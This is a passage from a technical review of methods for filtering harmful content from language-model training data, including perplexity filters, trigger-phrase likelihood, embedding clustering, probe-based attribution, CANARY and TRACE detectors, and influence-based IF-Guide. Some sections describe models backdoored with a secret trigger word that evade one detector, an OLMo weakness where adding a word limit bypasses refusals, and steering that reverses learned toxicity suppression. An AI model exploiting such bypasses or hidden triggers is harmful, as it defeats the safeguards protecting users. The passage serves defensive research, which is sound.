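Jansen and colleagues considered 1% a realistic share of harmful content and concluded that this method was the best. However, flagging 1% of documents at random would produce the same share. The F1 score is stronger evidence, but the test was easier than filtering a real corpus. The filter had to distinguish adult web pages from harmless documents from sources such as Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and company emails, whereas in practice it would have to distinguish them from other web pages.

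The low threshold also suggests that the model may have been scoring pages similar to those in its training data. An earlier model trained on only 2,634 documents had a best threshold of 2,906 and an F1 score of 78.4% on the validation set. Training on nine times as many documents reduced the best threshold to 13.51. That is about equivalent to choosing each word from 13 or 14 equally likely ones, a very low level of uncertainty for a simple n-gram model on new text. OSCAR's developers had not removed duplicates from most of this version of the corpus, so near-copies of the training pages could easily have appeared in the test set.

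The researchers also compared the filter's predictions with OSCAR's existing adult labels in two files, one they had used to train the model and one they had not used at all. The table gives their figures under the paper's headings.

| File | Documents | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for training | 119,325 | 28 | 118,110 | 0 | 1,187 |
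| Not used | 119,280 | 4 | 118,024 | 27 | 1,225 |

The last two headings appear to be swapped. True and false positives should add up to the number of documents the filter flagged. With the headings as printed, that is 28 + 0 = 28 in the first file and 4 + 27 = 31 in the second, or less than 0.03% of each. But the same filter flagged 1.01% of the earlier sample. With the headings swapped, the filter flagged 28 + 1,187 = 1,215 documents (1.02%) in the first file and 4 + 1,225 = 1,229 (1.03%) in the second, close to the earlier rate. The paper also describes the documents under "false negatives" as harmful ones that the filter newly discovered, which only makes sense if the filter flagged them.

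With this correction, the filter found all 28 labelled documents in the file used for training but only 4 of the 31 in the other file, a recall of 13%. Flagging the same number of documents at random would have found about 0.3, so the filter was much better than chance. With only 31 documents, the true recall could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%, but even the top of that range is far below the recall implied by the 99% F1 score. Jansen and colleagues think the adult content in their training files may differ from that in other files, and suggest training on all the labelled documents.

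It is harder to say how many of the other 1,225 flagged documents were harmful, because the researchers do not report checking them by hand. The lack of an adult label is only weak evidence that a page is harmless. The label appeared on just 0.03% of the documents in the unused file, whereas Luccioni and Viviano found ten or more sexual terms on 0.73% of the pages in another crawl.

### Where the adult labels came from

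The labels came from the UT1 website list. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, labelled a document as adult if its web address matched one of about 3.7 million entries in the list's adult category. The perplexity filter's definition of "harmful" therefore came from a list intended mainly for controlling internet access in schools. The filter essentially targeted pornography, although Jansen and colleagues describe the target as adult and harmful content.

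Abadji and colleagues checked the first 100 French documents labelled adult and found that 77 were sexually explicit, including some that were educational. Two of the others came from LGBTQI+ websites, and most of the remaining 21 came from sites that did not belong on the list. They supposed that adult sites had previously used those addresses. In the whole French corpus, about 3% of the documents labelled adult came from tetu.com, the website of an LGBTQI+ magazine. They also suspected that the list missed a lot of adult content, because an earlier study had found a larger proportion in a previous version of OSCAR.

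These errors affect both the filter and its test. A model trained on pages from an LGBTQI+ magazine may learn to treat similar pages as harmful. In the test, some documents the filter missed may not have been adult content. If the French error rate applies, about seven of the 31 labels in the unused file were wrong. The filter would then have found at most four of about 24 adult documents, or 17%, which is still low.

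OSCAR's developers nevertheless adopted the method. Since the January 2023 version, the corpus has included each document's perplexity under a model of harmful text. According to the OSCAR documentation, a lower number means a higher probability of harmful or adult content. The score is only an annotation, so users decide whether to filter with it and where to set the threshold. *GlotCC* (2024) describes another multilingual corpus, whose developers similarly labelled websites with UT1 categories but removed none on that basis, mainly because of the list's false positives.

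### Predicting a harmful sentence from a document

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, needed far fewer examples. They wrote four "trigger phrases", short statements of views that they wanted to remove. One was "Antifa is anti-American", and another claimed that Black people are inferior to white people. Instead of measuring how predictable a document is, they measured how likely a trigger phrase would be if it came straight after the document:

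1. Train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the unfiltered corpus.
2. Take an excerpt from the beginning of each document and add a trigger phrase. The two together can have at most 384 tokens.
3. Calculate log p(t | d), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the phrase t after the excerpt d.
4. Repeat this for each phrase, and remove the document if its highest score is above a threshold.

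A racist claim is more likely to follow a racist article than a recipe, so the article should get a higher score. Because every document is scored with the same phrase, unusual words in a document do not directly change its score, whereas they do change ordinary perplexity. But an article that criticises racism may also make a racist claim more likely, for example because it quotes similar statements.

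Eleven people from the researchers' company checked the method by labelling samples of documents. They counted identity-based hate speech, propaganda and misinformation as harmful. Documents with scores in the top 10% were proposed for removal.

| Human label | Proposed for removal | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Discusses or opposes harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
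| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The score correlates with harm, since harmful documents were 14 times as common among the proposed removals. But precision was only 9.43%, so the filter would remove more than nine other documents for each harmful one. Documents that discuss or oppose harmful views were about seven times as common among the proposed removals as among the documents to keep, so the method often flags criticism of harmful views as well as the views themselves.

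Ngo and colleagues do not report recall, but the table allows an estimate if the filter removes exactly the top 10%. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, it would remove 10,000, of which 943 would be harmful. The 90,000 remaining documents would include 594 harmful ones. Recall would then be

943 / (943 + 594) ≈ 61%,

and the harmful share of the corpus would fall from 1.54% to 0.66%.

The filter they used for training removed less than this, shrinking the dataset by only 3.7%, so its recall was probably below 61%. They applied a word list for slurs and explicit content, then a stricter score threshold. If harmful documents were spread evenly through the top 10%, removing the top 3.7% would catch about 23% of all harmful documents. The true figure is probably higher, because the highest-scoring documents are likely to be harmful more often.

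The score can match a view only loosely. For example, pages removed with the phrase about Antifa include angry political comments, but also a T-shirt advertisement and a website's comment rules, which ask readers not to post hateful material. These examples all scored only slightly above the threshold, so they are probably not typical of what the filter removed.

The method also depends on a fairly capable model and on well-written phrases. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the phrases. The researchers also tried to generate triggers automatically by searching for strings that would make a model produce harmful output. The search produced near-gibberish, and adding it to documents did not help find harmful ones, probably because it did not resemble natural language. Among the phrases that people wrote, those about politics worked better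 than those about sexism or homophobia. Ngo and colleagues suggest that this was because the corpus contained so much news.

They then trained models with 355 million parameters from scratch on different versions of the data. To measure toxicity, they scored 5,000 passages from each model with Perspective and calculated what they call maximum toxicity. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

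| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Word list only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Word list and one trigger phrase | 0.75–0.84 | 67.1–69.1% |
| Word list and all four phrases | 0.78 | 67.5% |

Using the trigger phrases with the word list reduced toxicity more than using the word list alone. Perspective was not used to choose which documents to remove, and it rated most of the documents proposed for removal as non-toxic. This test is therefore less circular than the one by Welbl and colleagues. But Perspective measures rudeness and abuse, so the result does not show whether the models became less likely to politely express the political and racial views in the trigger phrases.

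Small differences between the models may be due to chance. Filtering with one phrase, about "social justice warriors", gave a lower toxicity score than filtering with all four, even though the combined filter should remove more. The LAMBADA results are surprising too, because every document in the phrase-filtered data had also passed the word list. Ngo and colleagues think that the phrases improved the overall quality of the corpus, but they would need to train several models on each version to rule out random variation.

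They also trained the word-list model further on data filtered with the phrases, to test whether filtered data could repair an existing model. Using all four phrases reduced its toxicity from 0.88 to 0.80, nearly as low as training from scratch did. Using only the phrase about Black people left it at 0.88.

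## Finding unwanted data from clusters and directions in a model's representations

Perplexity reduces a document to one number, but a language model's internal representation of a text contains much more information. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. An embedding is a similar list that represents a whole text. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each text is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and texts with similar content are usually close together.

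Computing these numbers doesn't require a definition of harm, although the choice of model affects which texts count as similar. A developer can group nearby documents, look for documents far from the rest, or compare a model before and after training and trace the changes to the training data. All the experiments on harm in this section used data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), not pretraining corpora.

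### Clustering documents

Filtering by clusters takes four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each document.
2. Group the embeddings with a clustering algorithm. A common one, k-means, assigns each document to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats.
3. Read a few documents from each group, or have a language model describe them.
4. Remove the groups judged harmful.

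*Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) applies the first two steps to pretraining text and suggests starting with about 1,000 clusters. It then uses classifiers to identify low-quality clusters and removes them. The method is meant to improve the mixture of training data, so it does not show how well clustering finds harmful text.

Clustering can save a lot of labelling. Sampling 20 documents from each of 1,000 clusters means reading 20,000 documents, however large the corpus is. But a small sample can miss harmful documents in a mostly harmless cluster. If 5% of a cluster is harmful, the chance that 20 random documents include no harmful ones is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even if the sample includes one, removing the whole cluster would delete 19 harmless documents for each harmful one.

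Some documents may not belong to any cluster. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) clustered 2,048-dimensional embeddings of posts that the social network's moderation service had already labelled. The algorithm left posts outside dense regions unclustered, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis. A filter that did the same could leave unusual harmful documents unexamined. The researchers also named the clusters automatically so that nobody had to look at graphic material.

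### The direction of greatest variation

The second approach looks for the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used this in an early method for removing harmful examples from fine-tuning data. They assumed that most examples are harmless and lie near the average, while harmful ones lie further away in a shared direction. The method works as follows:

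1. Compute an embedding for each example and subtract the average embedding, which gives a centred list of numbers zᵢ for example i.
2. Put these lists in a matrix Z, with one row per example, and apply singular value decomposition. This factorises the matrix as Z = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V, called v₁, is the direction that maximises the sum of the squared projections (zᵢ · v)² over all examples, among directions v of length 1.
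3. Give each example the score sᵢ = (zᵢ · v₁)², its squared distance from the average along this direction.
4. Remove the examples that score above a threshold.

The method can also average the squared projections onto several directions.

Here are two invented datasets of five documents each, with embeddings of only two numbers. Both are already centred.

| Dataset | Documents | Position | Score |
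|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two harmless | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| First | Two harmless | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| First | One harmful | (4, 0) | 16 |
| Second | Three harmless, in English | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Second | One harmful, in English | (−1, 3) | 1 |
| Second | One harmless, in French | (4, 0) | 16 |

In the first dataset, the squared positions add up to 20 horizontally and 4 vertically. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the main direction is horizontal, and any threshold between 1 and 16 removes only the harmful document. In the second dataset, the sums are 20 and 12. The main direction is again horizontal, but it now separates the languages, so the same threshold removes the French document and keeps the harmful one.

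Using both directions does not solve the problem. The average scores in the second dataset are 1 for the harmless English documents, 5 for the harmful one and 8 for the French one. The vertical direction alone would work, but choosing it would require knowing which document was harmful.

### How well Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning worked

Choi and colleagues tested their method on sets of 3,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset labeled for harmfulness. Harmful examples made up 10% to 30% of each set. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

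Using only the first direction gave the best AUROC, 0.687, when 30% of the data was harmful and the embeddings came from Llama 2. Precision was 54% and recall 59%. The set contained 900 harmful examples, so the filter would have removed about 530 of them along with 452 harmless ones, reducing the harmful share of the data from 30% to about 18%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the filtered data and used a moderation model to count harmful responses.

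| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples | 40.9% |
| Without those a language model called harmful | 40.5% |
| Without a random selection | 37.5% |
| Without those the method flagged | 29.6% |
| Only examples labelled harmless | 32.0% |

The method reduced harmful responses much more than removing the same number of random examples did. It also did slightly better, by 2.4 percentage points, than removing every example labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues suggest that some examples labelled harmless still make the model less safe, but the difference could be partly due to chance.

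The evidence is weaker for a second dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which the share of harmful dialogues was unknown. Filtering lowered the share of harmful responses from 18.7% to 14.8%, but removing random examples lowered it to 16.3%, a drop more than half as large.

The method scores examples without labels, but the researchers used 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold and the number of directions, so the definition of harm behind those labels affected what the filter removed. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) relies on a definition more directly, because it selects fine-tuning data by comparing the data's representations with those of reference sets of safe and unsafe examples.

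### Tracing changes in behaviour to training data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for unwanted behaviour without deciding in advance what it would be. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers also released its training data and intermediate versions. In preference training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of responses to favour one response in each pair over the other. Language models wrote the responses, and another model graded them.

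The researchers compared the model before and after this training:

1. Give both versions the same prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots, and record their responses.
2. Feed both responses to the earlier version and average its activations over each response. Subtract the average for the old response from the average for the new one. The result represents the change in behaviour.
3. Do the same for each training pair, subtracting the average for the rejected response from the average for the accepted one. This represents what the pair teaches the model.
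4. Calculate the cosine similarity between each behaviour change and each training pair. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
5. Arrange the results in a matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each training pair, and group rows and columns that have similar patterns.
6. Read the prompts and training pairs in each group.

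For example, if a behaviour change is represented by the vector (3, 4), a training pair at (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 1 and may have contributed to the change. A pair at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, and one at (−3, −4) has a similarity of −1 and probably pushed the model towards the opposite behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri described four groups in a matrix made from random samples of 350 prompts and 350 pairs:

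- prompts to which the trained model gave answers with bold titles
- short greetings to which it gave longer replies
- harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before training but now answered, alongside training pairs that rewarded such answers
- training pairs that rewarded refusals, which had negative similarity to the same harmful requests

Separate tests confirmed the first two changes. The trained model used about six times as many bold markers, and its replies to greetings averaged 34 tokens instead of 20. Similar groups appeared in other random samples. In OLMo 3, a later model, the researchers used the method to find role-play prompts that produced harmful responses 39% of the time before preference training and 70% afterwards.

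The harmful group in OLMo 2 included a weakness that ordinary safety tests could miss. The model usually refused a harmful request sent alone but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The method can only find changes that appear in responses to the prompts it uses, so it would have missed this group if none of those prompts had been harmful requests.

### Removing or relabelling the data

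To find more of the training pairs responsible, the researchers had to specify the behaviour they wanted to remove. A language model wrote 8,000 prompts in 20 categories of harmful behaviour, and another rated the responses for toxicity. The researchers selected 150 prompts that produced toxic responses only from the trained model and only with the added instruction. They averaged the corresponding behaviour changes into one direction, called a probing vector, and ranked all training pairs by their similarity to it.

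They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful responses to 120 test prompts. The model trained on the unchanged data did so 7.6% of the time. The gradient-based method estimates influence from how training on each pair would change the model's parameters.

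| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Probing vector | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gradient-based | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Using the probing vector to remove 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%. This is good evidence that the method found data that contributed to the behaviour. But 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, and choosing pairs by toxicity ratings worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000. Directly judging harmfulness may therefore work better for a developer who wants to lose as little data as possible.

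Removing data did not noticeably affect the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, but swapping random pairs had the same effect. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probing vector, excluding the cost of building the vector, and $500 with toxicity ratings.

Xiao and Aranguri also used a version of their ranking to identify four language models that had written a disproportionate share of the suspect responses. Removing every pair with a response from any of these models reduced harmful responses to 1.2%, the best result in the study. This removed much more data, since the four models had written the accepted response in about 24% of all pairs.

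### Deciding which group is harmful

This method still requires a definition of harm, but only after the search. The matrix does not show that complying with harmful requests is worse than using bold titles. Xiao and Aranguri made that judgement after reading the groups, and they say their method relies on people to interpret the results. A language model could interpret them instead, but it would apply its own idea of harm or one from its instructions.

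This order helps because people can recognise a problem they would not have thought to list. But it does not settle disagreements about harm, and people would have to judge each cluster as a whole unless they ranked or labelled its documents separately.

Other tools for finding unexpected differences have the same limitation. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to find properties that are more common in one dataset than in others, without naming them first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses learned features to compare models, but presents this as a first step that needs further validation. Such complex tools may not be necessary, since *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that simpler methods that use a language model to compare responses are competitive with sparse autoencoders.

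### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) proposes a way to detect whether a model's fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. It flags the model, not individual documents, so a developer would still need another method to find the harmful examples.

CANARY gives 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and takes the difference between their activations at a middle layer. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, which Rathi and Radford also used to label medical tokens. It sets features associated with writing style to zero, converts the rest back into activations, and uses the squared length of the result as a score. A developer compares the average score with that of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

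Parekh tested this mainly on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a mixture of good and harmful medical advice. AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method based on the model's responses found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so Parekh also tested whether the score responds specifically to harm. CANARY could not distinguish models fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens from clean ones (AUROC of about 0.5). This supports the claim that the score is specific to harm, but the test covered only two alternatives to harmful data. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on even ordinary tasks substantially changes sparse autoencoder features. After 1,600 steps of training on a language-understanding task, the features in one deep layer had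 a cosine similarity of only 0.602 with their original values.

It is also unclear what the score measures. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%. If the score reflected how much harmful material a model had learned from, the gap should probably have grown more.

CANARY doesn't need labelled examples, but it does need a trusted original model and a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, so someone must judge that the clean model's training data was harmless. Detection was weaker for SmolLM2, another small model, with an AUROC of about 0.82 at 5% contamination. It was also weaker, at 0.82 to 0.86, when fine-tuning used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters. Parekh tested only models with up to two billion parameters, and the only harmful data was medical advice.

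In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CANARY on four larger models, with seven to eight billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. Average AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73. They found no official code and rebuilt the method from its description, so their version may differ from Parekh's.

Their own method, TRACE, compares the changes in a model's parameters with the changes produced by known harmful and harmless training. It had an average AUROC of 0.91 or higher in the same tests. But its AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, on models trained to produce toxic text after a secret trigger word, a kind of training that was not among the reference examples. Adding examples of it raised the AUROC to 0.72.

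### Applying these methods to pretraining

No published study appears to have tested clustering, outlier detection or data attribution of this kind as a harm filter for a full pretraining corpus. *Nemotron-CLIMB* clusters pretraining data, but for quality rather than harm. Rathi and Radford's token filter also used a model's representations, but they chose medicine as the target in advance.

Outlier detection would be harder on a pretraining corpus, partly because harmful text is much rarer there than in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. If harmful documents make up a share p of the corpus, and their average representation lies a distance D from that of harmless documents, this separation adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. That is 0.21D² when p is 30% but 0.0099D² when p is 1%, about 21 times less. Differences in language, subject or format would then be more likely to determine the direction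 of greatest variance.

The second difficulty is low precision. The filter's precision was 54% in the test at 30% prevalence, and it would fall to about 2.7% at 1% prevalence if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

The other two methods would need larger changes. Web pages do not come with a rejected alternative, so a developer could not represent what a model would learn from each page by subtracting one response from another. CANARY compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted original, but pretraining starts from random parameters, so there is no earlier trained model to compare against.

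## Filtering by a document's effect on the trained model

A filter can also score a document by how much it contributes to unwanted behaviour. Measuring this exactly requires training the model with and without the document and comparing the results. For a corpus of a billion documents, that would take a billion extra training runs, so researchers estimate the effects from a single trained model.

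### What would change without this document?

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. Removing the document is equivalent to reducing its weight to zero.

A toy model with one parameter, θ, learns from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. The average loss is lowest when θ equals the average of the numbers, so training sets θ to 4. If the number 10 gets a small extra weight ε, the best θ rises at a rate of 10 − 4 = 6 per unit of ε. Each number starts with a weight of 1/5, so removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/5, and the estimated change in θ is −6/5 = −1.2. The average of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because it is linear, while the true effect grows faster than linearly as the weight falls.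 With a thousand numbers instead of five, the estimate would be almost exact.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, derive the general formula for language models in the same way:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- z is a training document, and θ is the list of all the model's parameters after training.
- L(z) is the model's loss on the document, which falls as the model predicts its words better.
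- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss, a list that shows how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, −∇L(z).
- f(θ) is a number that measures some behaviour, such as the log probability of an insult after a particular prompt. ∇f(θ) is its gradient, and ᵀ turns that list into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.
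- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that shows how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The inverse Hessian converts the document's push into an estimated change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters there would quickly raise the loss on the other documents, and larger where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then gives the estimated change in behaviour. A positive score means that more weight on the document would strengthen the behaviour. Removing one of N equally weighted documents should change f by about −influence(z)/N.

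In the example with five numbers, H is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If f is θ, its gradient is 1, and the formula gives −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, as before.

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent of one another. Earlier researchers had applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

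### Gradient similarity

A method that takes less compute leaves out the Hessian, which is equivalent to replacing it with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of ∇f(θ) and −∇L(z). It estimates how one small training step on the document would change f, because a step of size η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), and so changes f by about −η∇f(θ)ᵀ∇L(z). The estimate doesn't account for later training on other documents, which may undo the change.

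Some researchers use the cosine similarity of the two gradients instead, so that a document doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, compared cosine similarity with EK-FAC on fine-tuning data. EK-FAC was slightly better at choosing which examples to remove, but cosine similarity was much faster.

### Choosing unwanted outputs

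Neither method requires labelled training documents, but developers still have to choose the behaviour that f measures. Researchers usually collect queries, which are prompts paired with unwanted answers, and average the gradients of the answers' log probabilities. The unwanted answers therefore define harm in place of document labels, so a developer who collects insults will get a different filter from one who collects instructions for making weapons.

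The filter uses these outputs as seed examples, but it does not search for documents that resemble them. In principle, it could trace a dangerous answer to a textbook that shares little of the answer's wording.

Coalson and colleagues first tried having the model generate toxic text, but it did so too rarely and with too little variety. They instead used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and continuations, and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. Continuations scoring above 0.75 became toxic queries and those below 0.25 became safe ones, which gave about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 safe examples. In a later test, 10,000 queries, half of them toxic, worked almost as well as the full set, while 1,000 worked clearly worse. The researchers did not have to label examples by hand, but they adopted Detoxify's definition of toxicity.

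### Separating harm from ordinary language

Plain influence scores did not work well as a filter. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small research model, on a billion tokens from OpenWebText. They used EK-FAC to score the training examples against the toxic queries, removed those with the highest influence, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

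A document that teaches the model to use commas and the word "the" makes nearly every sentence more likely, including toxic ones. The researchers found many such common tokens in the high-scoring documents. They corrected for this with differential influence, which subtracts the average gradient of the safe queries from that of the toxic queries.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, one for general fluency and one for insults. The toxic queries have an average gradient of (3, 2) and the safe queries (3, 0), so the difference is (0, 2). Document A is a news article that pushes the parameters by (2, 0), and document B is an abusive comment that pushes them by (0, 1). The Hessian is the identity matrix.

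| Document | Plain score | Differential score |
|---|---|---|
| A (news article) | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 0 |
| B (abusive comment) | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

A filter that used plain scores would remove the news article first. With differential scores, it would remove the abusive comment first.

A realistic Hessian might correct part of this error. Almost every document depends on the fluency parameter, so the loss might curve more steeply along it. If it curved six times as steeply, the article's plain score would fall from 6 to 1. But Coalson and colleagues included an approximate Hessian in the test that failed, so this correction was not enough in practice.

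*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* describes the same problem. Unsafe examples contain some tokens that make them unsafe and many neutral ones, such as common words and harmless facts, which add noise to the comparison with training data. The paper's method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces this noise in the representations of both the unsafe examples and the training data. It improved the detection of gender bias and of training data that leads a model to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). The method still requires someone to choose a small set of unsafe examples.

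### IF-Guide

Coalson and colleagues combined differential influence with two other changes. They scored tokens instead of whole documents, and they trained the model to avoid the selected tokens instead of deleting them. Their full method, IF-Guide, works as follows:

1. Calculate a differential score for every token. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence can be divided among them.
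2. Mark the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Rank the documents by a combination of how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens' scores are.
4. Starting with the highest-ranked document, select the marked tokens and one neighbour on each side. Stop when the selection reaches 2% of all tokens in the corpus.
5. Train a model from scratch with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

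The new training loss for a document is

−(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gives the token. Lowering this loss means making ordinary tokens more likely and selected tokens less likely. With λ = 0, the model learns nothing from predicting the selected tokens, as in the loss masking that Rathi and Radford tested. The researchers used λ = 1. At higher values, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

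The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Each model generated 25 short continuations for each prompt, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. Maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. ToxiGen-RoBERTa is a second classifier, designed to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes.

| Method | Maximum toxicity (Detoxify) | Maximum toxicity (ToxiGen-RoBERTa) | Perplexity |
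|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.7 |
| Word list | 0.458 | 0.450 | 18.5 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.6 |
| Preference training | 0.437 | 0.401 | 19.1 |
| Steering with a second model | 0.162 | 0.286 | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity more than the other methods, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity of 22.2 is higher than the 20.8 of an unfiltered Pythia model with only 410 million parameters. The effect was smaller for the smaller Pythia models and larger for Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models got worse because they had too little training data, and that the problem would shrink with a realistic amount, but their experiments do not test this.

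Part of the measured reduction in toxicity also depends on which classifier scores the results. IF-Guide used Detoxify to choose its queries, and its reduction was fivefold when Detoxify also scored the results but 2.2-fold with the second classifier. The toxicity filter also used Detoxify and so had the same advantage, which makes comparing the two methods fairer than considering either result alone. But IF-Guide's lead over the filter also narrowed. Its toxicity score was 3.2 times lower than the filter's with Detoxify and 1.6 times lower with the second classifier. Some of this change may reflect the difference between explicit and implicit toxicity, not just the reuse of Detoxify. IF-Guide still had the lowest score with both classifiers.

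### Finding harmful tokens and penalising them

The results for Pythia-1B combine the benefit of finding the right tokens with the benefit of penalising them. A test with λ = 0 separates the two, because the model then ignores the selected tokens without a penalty. Coalson and colleagues ran it on Pythia-410M:

| Training | Maximum toxicity (Detoxify) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.57 | 20.8 |
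| Documents flagged by Detoxify replaced | 0.36 | 20.6 |
| Selected tokens ignored (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 20.8 |
| Selected tokens penalised (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 21.9 |

Ignoring the tokens selected by influence worked slightly better than filtering with Detoxify and did not affect fluency. This step accounted for only about a quarter of IF-Guide's advantage over the toxicity filter. The penalty accounted for the rest, as well as the loss of fluency. A developer who only wants to leave text out of training should therefore expect the smaller improvement.

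Even the smaller improvement is not due to influence scores alone, because IF-Guide selected individual tokens while the toxicity filter replaced whole training examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens can work better than filtering documents even when both methods use classifiers. A more informative test would compare influence scores with a classifier that scores tokens, and apply the same penalty to the tokens each one selects.

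The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers selected no neighbouring tokens, maximum toxicity for Pythia-410M rose to 0.44, and with two neighbours on each side it was 0.48. Both results are worse than filtering with Detoxify. The researchers tried several settings and chose those that best balanced toxicity and fluency, so the measures used to evaluate the filter also influenced it. A developer who used IF-Guide against another kind of harm might have to tune it again.

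Penalising toxic tokens also has a different effect from leaving them out. Coalson and colleagues calculated the direction in Pythia-1B's activations that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they pushed the final layer of the IF-Guide model in the opposite direction, its maximum toxicity rose to 1.0. They conclude that the model had learned to suppress toxicity. The inner layers gave little probability to toxic words, which they take as a sign that the model avoids toxic concepts. But the first result suggests that someone with access to the model's activations could reverse the suppression, which weakens the case for using the method on open-weight models.

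The penalty can also work after pretraining. Training existing models further with it, on up to 800 million tokens, reduced maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by no more than 0.5%. For reducing toxicity alone, this seems a better tradeoff than using the penalty from the start of pretraining.

### Attributing behaviour to a concept

A harmful output often contains details unrelated to the harm. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose answer to a question about revenge recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer mainly to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cookery.

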